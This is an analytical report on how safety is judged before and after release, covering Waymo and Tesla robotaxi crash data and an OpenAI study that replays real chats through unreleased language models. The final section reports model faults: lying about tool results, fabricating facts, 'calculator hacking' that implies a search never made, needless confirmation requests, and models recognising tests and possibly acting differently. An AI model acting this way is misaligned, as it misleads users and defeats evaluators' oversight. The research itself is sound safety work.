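Waymo's own rate is fairly similar in all five places, which is good evidence that ordinary driving skill carries over to new cities. The human benchmark varies much more, so the percentage reduction in a particular city depends heavily on whether its benchmark is accurate.

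The figures for new cities are still uncertain. Atlanta's rate corresponds to only about seven injury crashes. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes, but the human benchmark implies only about two, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

An independent study produced broadly similar results to Waymo's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo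 had only recently begun driverless operation there, so that result is probably based on few miles.

Some critics object to comparing new cars that have expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That probably explains part of the difference, but emergency braking mostly stops a car from running into the one ahead. Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Its front-to-rear crashes were only 48% lower.

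The objection matters more to someone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with good safety features than to someone asking whether robotaxis have made these streets more dangerous. There is strong evidence that Waymo's robotaxis have not.

Waymo's safety evidence is much weaker on deaths, because the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses the average death rate for all American roads. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, which its cars now use.

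### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended the folding stop sign on its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop.

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included a feature to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo began releasing a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. A car running it could calculate, while waiting for a school bus, that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The fault required both the older feature and the new predictions, so years of driving with the older software could not have revealed it.

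Waymo released the new version gradually and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first failure it knows of came on 22 September, so the gradual release does not seem to have caught the fault. Waymo found the failure through its own monitoring.

On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus near children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month. A media report on the Atlanta incident led the federal regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were highly likely because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

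Many of the others were discovered in Austin, where school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator's director of defect investigations (Topka, 2025).

Waymo knew of 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November that it attributed to the fault. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 50 miles a day would have taken about eight months to get one citation. The fault was still far more frequent than Cruise's. Nobody was hurt, so it did not appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

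### Violations after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix on all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a software recall in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and refused to suspend service around school hours.

TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the problem was being fixed. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations between the November update and late January 2026.

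One of them had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

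A fix to the software's priorities could not have prevented that mistake. The mistake also shows that the software still gets some human help after the driver is removed. Waymo has to test how well its remote staff judge a scene from the car's cameras, and whether the car should follow their answer when it contradicts what its sensors detect.

The November fix may also have missed older problems. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If some came before 20 August, the new software cannot have caused them all.

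In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. It found that most of the incidents had occurred after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the public counts from January, when most known violations in Austin dated from before the fix. Either many more violations occurred in the following weeks, or NHTSA is counting incidents that the schools did not report.

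Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays.

Waymo has also argued that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would need to count how often each group encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo says its cars have thousands of these encounters a week nationwide, but it has not given a figure for Austin.

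On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's model and assumes the human was also travelling at 17 mph. A cautious driver might have slowed before the child appeared, because there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including their speed.

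### New weather and new roads

Two recalls in 2026 came from conditions that Waymo's earlier driving had rarely or never included. One followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it. San Antonio isn't among the five areas in Waymo's crash statistics. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered driverless software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years.

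Waymo did not yet have a software fix, but on the same day it used maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. TTNews reports that it also temporarily suspended service in the city. A major advantage of a geofence is that a company that owns every car can withdraw the whole fleet from a dangerous situation within hours of the first incident, while its engineers are still working on the cause.

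Waymo was less successful with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June.

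Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The rule of three assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same set of cones. Ten million miles without encountering a closure provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle one, and when one appears, several cars may fail before anyone intervenes. Engineers should therefore count the different construction zones, floods and school buses the cars have handled, as well as the miles they have driven.

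Operating in limited areas was a good way to learn about ordinary crashes. Within a few million miles, Waymo could show that its cars injured people less often than human drivers, and the result has held as the service has grown. Rare combinations of events, software changes and unfamiliar conditions caused the later failures.

Confirming on the road that a fix has worked is also difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a fault now occurs less than once in 1.2 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 3.6 million miles without a recurrence. By mid-2026, Waymo was driving that far in about a week, which would be enough if those miles included enough school buses. For the fault in Cruise's cars, the same test would take between 30 million and 300 million miles.

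## Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one. Federal crash reports cover both periods, but comparing them gives limited evidence of how much the monitors contributed to safety. There have been few crashes, Tesla withheld the details for most of a year, and the fleet and the cities served changed while Tesla was removing the monitors.

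### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

The service began on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A monitor sitting in the front passenger seat could stop the car by pressing a button, as Origo's *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető autók!* (2026) describes. Within days, NHTSA was looking into reports that the cars had broken traffic laws, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

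Tesla had aimed for 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025. IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* put the number at about 30, all with human monitors on board. Tesla had about 130 more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, but California's rules require an employee behind the wheel, so that service is supervised driving.

Tesla began to remove the monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026, though some cars still had one in March. In April it opened in Dallas and Houston with no monitors, as OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* records. The fleet stayed small until the summer and then grew very quickly:

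| Date | Tesla robotaxis in Texas | Safety monitors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About a dozen | In every car |
| December 2025 | About 30 | In every car |
| August 2026 | 181 registered | Mostly removed |
| 25 October 2026 | 970 registered | Mostly removed |
| Start of December 2026 | About 1,700 | Mostly removed |

The August figure comes from Alvarez's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), and the October figure from Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The last figure is less reliable because it rests on a remark by Kimbal Musk, a Tesla board member. Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026) reported him saying that the company had about 700 robotaxis in Austin and 1,000 in Dallas.

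By December, the Austin geofence had reached the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Model Ys in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. Tesla also ran driverless cars in Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

*Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to 1 million by 3 September. By 18 October it was 3.1 million, 95% of it in Texas. Tesla drove about seven times as far between July and October as in all the months before. Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, to be 95% confident that a stage of that length will pass without an injury, one must have been a little over 92% confident before the driverless testing began that the cars had no fault that could cause one. Most of the confidence therefore had to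 come from something other than the driverless record. Tesla was also adding a new model and new cities, which the formula does not cover.

On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not explain whether this figure includes supervised driving. It probably does, because Tesla's public counter of driverless miles stood at 3.6 million on 25 October and was rising by about 75,000 a day. The fleet would have had to average about 167,000 a day to reach 10 million by 2 December.

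### Crashes with and without monitors

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Gioino (2026) estimates in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 57,000 miles. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic of Tesla who writes as Motorhead (2026) counts 24 crashes involving the driverless cars in NHTSA's data up to September, over nearly 2 million miles.

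| Period | Crashes | Miles (estimated) | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The intervals are wide because small counts vary a lot by chance. A fleet that averages anywhere from 7.7 to 23.5 crashes per 800,000 miles could plausibly have 14 over that distance. Dividing 800,000 miles by each of those averages gives the two ends of the interval in the first row.

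The driverless cars crashed 31% less often per mile than the earlier cars with monitors. If the true rates were the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The data are consistent with a driverless crash rate anywhere from 65% lower to a third higher than the earlier rate. We can't tell from these counts alone whether removing the monitors made the service safer, more dangerous or neither.

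The crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars seems to have fallen, though the numbers are too small to be sure. By Tesla's figures, the cars had roughly one crash per 50,000 miles up to the end of July and one per 100,000 in August and September. Motorhead argues that they have been getting worse, because they had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, but by Tesla's figures the mileage grew faster than the number of crashes.

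The mileage is the weakest part of all these calculations. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, as it explains on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, so outsiders have to estimate the distance from company statements. For the nine crashes up to November 2025, Origo used 500,000 miles, or one crash per 56,000 miles, and Gioino gives 700,000, or one per 78,000.

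Gioino's figures are also for paid miles. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If "paid miles" leaves out the driving between passengers, the fleet drove more than 800,000 miles and its real crash rate was lower.

### What Tesla's crash narratives revealed

Companies describe each crash to NHTSA in a short narrative. NHTSA's rules let them request confidentiality for three items: the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating within its design limits. Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to withhold every narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress.

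In May 2026, Tesla released the narratives of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. A safety monitor was in the car every time. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorts them into three groups:

- In eight, someone else hit the robotaxi. It was standing still in six of these, for example at a red light when a city bus scraped it with its bicycle rack.
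- In seven, the robotaxi touched something while the software was driving.
- In two, a teleoperator was driving.

Of the seven, one involved a dog that ran into the road and another began with a punctured tyre. The other five all suggest that the software was poor at judging its distance from small or awkward objects. The car drove into a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, scraped its mirror on a parked tow truck, backed into a wooden pole and reversed into a kerb.

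A small first stage can reveal a common fault like this with little harm. It appeared in Tesla's fleet of about 30 cars at speeds of 1 to 18 mph, and nobody was hurt. It is less clear that Tesla fixed the fault before expanding. In September 2026, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb at up to 3 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

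While the crash narratives were secret, outsiders had little more than a count and a few details, such as speed and what the car had hit. They could not see that other people had caused about half of the crashes, or that Tesla's own remote drivers had caused two. Electrek, which had often criticized the secrecy, acknowledged that many of the crashes were not Tesla's fault.

Tesla still withholds descriptions of some crashes. Four more Cybercab crashes happened in September 2026 during tests with drivers at the wheel, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla kept the descriptions confidential and reported these as driver-assistance crashes, so they do not appear in the robotaxi record.

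### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The headline of Gioino's article is that Tesla's robotaxis are four times worse than human drivers. The article compares the robotaxis' one crash per 57,000 miles with Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, and by that measure the robotaxis would be nearly nine times worse. Origo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which raises the human rate to one per 200,000 miles and lowers the ratio to 3.5.

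All three ratios are probably too high, because robotaxi companies must report contacts that a human driver would never mention. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a tow truck removes a vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. The company must report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. But if the robotaxi struck something or was the only vehicle involved, the company must report the crash however minor the damage.

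A robotaxi scratching its bumper on a pole at 1 mph therefore counts as a crash, though a human driver would probably not report the same scrape. In the 43 robotaxi reports Tesla had filed by autumn 2026, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph.

Removing the crashes that other people caused would lower the robotaxi figure, but we'd have to remove them from the human figure too, since many human drivers in the crash statistics were also hit while stopped at a red light. Fault can also be hard to assign. In July 2025, a robotaxi waiting to turn right crept forward at 2 mph and an SUV ran into the back of it. The SUV's driver was legally responsible, but Electrek asks whether such hesitant driving makes collisions like this more likely.

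More serious events are easier to compare, because people report most of them whoever is driving, but a small fleet has few of them.

### "Zero notable incidents"

In April 2026, Tesla's software chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the driverless cars had had "zero incidents", according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). NHTSA's data supports this, since the first driverless crashes date from May. In July he changed the claim slightly, saying that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026).

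Even if the claim is true for some reasonable meaning of "notable", notable incidents could still happen as often as once every 127,000 miles, by the rule of three. That is a weak guarantee, because human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, and a fleet only as safe as they are would have had a 29% chance of having none.

The word "notable" also excludes every crash that Tesla had reported by then. It is fair to leave out the two reported for June, in which the robotaxi was stationary and another driver caused the collision. But in May a robotaxi in Houston had hit a tree stump while a teleoperator was driving it. Tesla may not consider a slow collision with a stump notable, or may not blame the software for it. The rule of three works only if the event is defined before counting, because a company that decides afterwards which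 incidents are notable can always reach zero.

Tesla gave better evidence in October, in a safety report covering the 3.1 million driverless miles up to the 18th. The company claimed no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. The table compares these results with Tesla's own estimates for human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at that rate |
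|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

The third zero means very little, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably also have recorded zero. The first zero depends on how Tesla counts injuries, although it looks the most impressive. According to Tesla Mag's summary of the method, Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla says it excluded, for example, a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and a person in the SUV went to hospital.

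Another case is harder to reconcile with the claim. In September, a robotaxi carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care. The report to NHTSA lists this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may not accept the rider's account, or may not count hitting a pothole as a collision.

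Even with both cases added, two injury crashes would be far fewer than 9.1. But the comparison is fair only if Tesla's estimate for human drivers also leaves out crashes in which someone else made the first contact.

The airbag figure is less open to interpretation, and it is good evidence that the robotaxis have fewer severe collisions than the average driver would. It doesn't show that they have fewer than a person driving a modern Tesla would. According to Tesla's European application, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about one major collision per million miles on local roads in North America. At that rate, we would expect three over this distance, with a 4% chance of none. The rate on arterial roads was less than half that, which raises the chance of none to 24%.

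Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools. None of the incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they would not affect any figure in Tesla's report.

### What the monitors were doing

A car with a safety monitor on board is a different system from the same car without one. Electrek called a crash every 55,000 miles with a monitor on board "not even close" to good enough for a robotaxi, because it reasoned that the monitors must have been preventing other crashes. That reasoning is sensible, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

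Let $s$ be the rate at which the software makes mistakes that would end in a crash, $c$ the share of those crashes that a monitor prevents, and $o$ the rate of crashes that a monitor can't prevent, such as a truck running into the back of a stopped car. Leaving teleoperators aside, the crash rates are

$$\text{with a monitor: } s(1-c)+o \qquad\qquad \text{without: } s+o$$

The software caused seven of the first 14 crashes, other people caused six, and a teleoperator caused one. If the monitors had been preventing half of the software's crashes, removing them would have doubled the seven to 14 and raised the total from 14 to 21 per 800,000 miles. At that rate, the driverless cars would have had about 52 crashes over 2 million miles, but they had 24.

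So the monitors may have prevented far fewer than half. This is plausible for the minor contacts in the narratives, because a person in the passenger seat can hardly see a kerb behind the car's rear wheel. Or they may have prevented many, and Tesla improved the software before it removed the monitors. Tesla may also have sent the first driverless cars to easier streets. Each of these explanations would produce the same crash count.

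Tesla could have separated these explanations in early 2026, when cars with and without monitors were both driving in Austin. If it had randomly assigned monitors to cars with the same software on the same streets, any lasting difference in crashes would have been due to the monitors. But at 12 crashes per million miles, an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase would have required about 6.6 million miles of driving in each group.

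Records of the monitors' interventions would give an answer much sooner than crash counts. Tesla could apply parallel deduction to each time a monitor stopped the car. The method has weaknesses, but it would draw on hundreds of events instead of a couple of dozen crashes. James (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the company has not published such data for its driverless service.

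The monitors may also be most useful in events too rare to appear in these counts. In the Cruise crash, for example, someone on board could have pressed a stop button before the car pulled over. Tesla had driven 800,000 miles, by Gioino's estimate, when it began to remove the monitors. That is so few miles that even a perfect record with monitors on board would have given almost no evidence of what the cars would do in that situation without them.

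### Crashes under remote drivers

Even with the monitor removed, Tesla's teleoperators can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the company told lawmakers that this lets it move a car from a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) lists five crashes that happened this way:

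| Date | City | What the teleoperator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after driving up a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Under 10 mph, if within Tesla's limit |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The first of the five caused a minor injury. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the teleoperator took over, according to Motorhead. In Dallas, for example, the car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV on a residential street.

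Electrek (2026) points out that nobody outside Tesla can calculate the teleoperators' crash rate, because the company does not publish how often they take over or how far they drive. If they drove, say, one in every 1,000 of the 2 million driverless miles, their three crashes since January would amount to one per 670 miles, compared with one per 95,000 for the rest of the driving. That comparison would be somewhat unfair to teleoperators, because they take over only when the car is already in a difficult spot and have to judge distances through its cameras.

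Tesla reported all five crashes to NHTSA with its automated system "verified engaged", but Motorhead objects that a person was driving. Tesla may have reported them this way because NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before. A more serious problem is that two of the five reports did not mark a remote operator in the driver field. Readers could learn that a person had been driving only from the narrative, and Tesla withheld the narratives for the two earliest crashes until May 2026.

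Waymo uses remote staff differently. It told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that they advise the software, which can accept or reject the advice. A trained employee can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, but Waymo said it had never done this outside training. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote driver in control in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote advice can also be wrong, as when a Waymo assistant in Michigan misjudged a school bus.

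Tesla's safety report includes collisions in which a remote operator was helping or driving, which is the right choice for judging the service as a whole. But its results apply only while remote help stays as good as it was. With 30 cars, an operator could probably respond at once to any car that got stuck. With 1,700, the same number of operators would have far less time for each car, and passengers or traffic might have to wait. Tesla would need to track how long stuck cars wait for help as well as how often cars crash, because fleet growth can slow that help even if the software doesn't change.

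## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased AI model

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of a replay test the company calls Deployment Simulation. The test is the closest counterpart of shadow mode for language models, although it uses recorded conversations instead of live ones. The study also compares the test's forecasts with what happened after release, a comparison Tesla does not appear to have published for its shadow mode.

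OpenAI presented earlier work of this kind in December 2025, calling it "production evaluations". The 2026 study took its categories of misaligned behaviour from that work, with small changes.

### The procedure

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a packing list for Oslo and then asked it to look up the weather there. OpenAI could use that conversation to test GPT-5.4 as follows:

1. Engineers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, here the question about the weather, and delete everything after it.
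2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, the grader, checks each answer for a fixed list of known faults. It might find that GPT-5.4 invented a forecast without searching for one. The share of answers with a given fault is the prediction for that fault.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real answers, and the engineers compare the two rates.

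Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented forecasts in both samples, the predicted rate can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software, so the results may not apply to them.

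For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of fault before looking at the real data. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April and began looking at the outcomes the next day. Nobody could have fitted the forecasts to the results, but the main published forecasts date from after the release.

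OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 answers.

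| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is a success, since the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. In the last two rows, the simulation predicted large improvements, but the opposite happened.

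To be useful, the simulation has to predict better than simply assuming that the new model will have the same faults as the old one, at the same rates. It was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 faults, but no better on average. It did better on the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer on 8 of them.

OpenAI argues that these large changes matter most. That's true, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change. Selecting them afterwards also guarantees that a guess of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every case counted.

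The best-known result also comes from a small sample. For large changes, the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, which uses "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models answered them badly. The cases were spread over three releases and limited to disallowed content such as hate or violence. Williams and colleagues give these details in an appendix, but The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% without giving the number of cases.

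Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism. Its challenging prompts had produced no unsafe answers on that subject from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the usual test 7. If we also include small changes, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but by less than the headline result suggests. The misses on extremism do reveal a weakness in the usual test, however. Extremist answers rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, and the test couldn't detect the rise because every model scored perfectly on that subject.

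The forecasts registered before release did not beat either the no-change guess or the challenging prompts by a statistically convincing margin. The April forecasts initially beat the challenging prompts clearly, with a p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmation. They were open about corrections that went against their own method, which makes the rest of the study easier to trust.

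### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. A user could easily think the model had looked up the answer.

A replay test could reveal this fault even if the old conversations didn't contain it, because the new model writes new answers. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have discovered the fault before GPT-5.1's release. However, they ran the audit in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. It was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. One success is encouraging, but we can't use it to estimate what share of new faults the audit would miss.

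The same fault then produced the study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real answers had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they had generated the answers with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a problem they have since fixed.

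OpenAI now uses the method before releases. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content. It also reported no calculator hacking in the simulation. The improved setup makes this result more believable than the earlier forecast of almost none, but only a check against real conversations could confirm it.

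OpenAI could not do that check for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing its forecasts to compare them fairly with the real rates. A developer that improves its test with every release may never find out how good the last version of the test was. Keeping a copy of the old setup and running it alongside the new one would solve this.

### Whether the model recognises a test

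Driving software in shadow mode makes the same calculations as it would if it were controlling the car. A language model, however, may behave differently if something in the conversation suggests a test, and a developer could then wrongly conclude from the test that the model behaves well in general. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that suggest a test.

To measure this, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The researchers also searched the reasoning the model wrote before answering for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. They found such signs in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of tests for scheming.

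This is the strongest result in the study because it rests on large samples and very large differences. Part of the gap exists because many of the conventional tests looked like exams or asked for a file called `solution.py`, but that doesn't affect the close match between real and replayed conversations.

The averages come mostly from everyday requests, in which the model has little to gain from behaving differently. They are less informative about the rare conversations in which it could cheat or get around a restriction. If those conversations look unusual enough to make the model suspect a test even in real use, replaying them will not remove that suspicion.

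Other researchers have confirmed that artificial tests look artificial to models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues on Petri, a tool that automatically stages conversations to probe a model for misconduct. Models rated the staged conversations as less realistic than matching real ones in 95% of comparisons. The 2026 paper narrows this gap by placing the model inside the same software that coding agents use in practice, with the same instructions and tools. This could usefully complement replay, because a developer can stage situations that no past user has created.

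### The user's missing reply

Like shadow mode, a replay test is open-loop, and the conversation stops after the new model's one answer. Evaluators therefore can't see whether a confusing answer would lead to a follow-up question, or how the next fifty messages would go if the answer flatters a user who is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

A replay can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because the old model wrote the earlier answers. A new model might slowly lead users towards a delusion over twenty answers, but in a replay it writes only the last one, after nineteen by the old model.

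Williams and colleagues measured the effect of replaying a model on another model's conversations. They replayed GPT-5.4 first on GPT-5.2's conversations and then on its own, which contain its earlier answers and the users' replies to them, and compared the results. They calculate that with a perfect test setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The missing reactions therefore seem to matter far less in chat than they would in driving. This makes sense because most of the faults on the list, such as made-up facts, can appear within a single answer.

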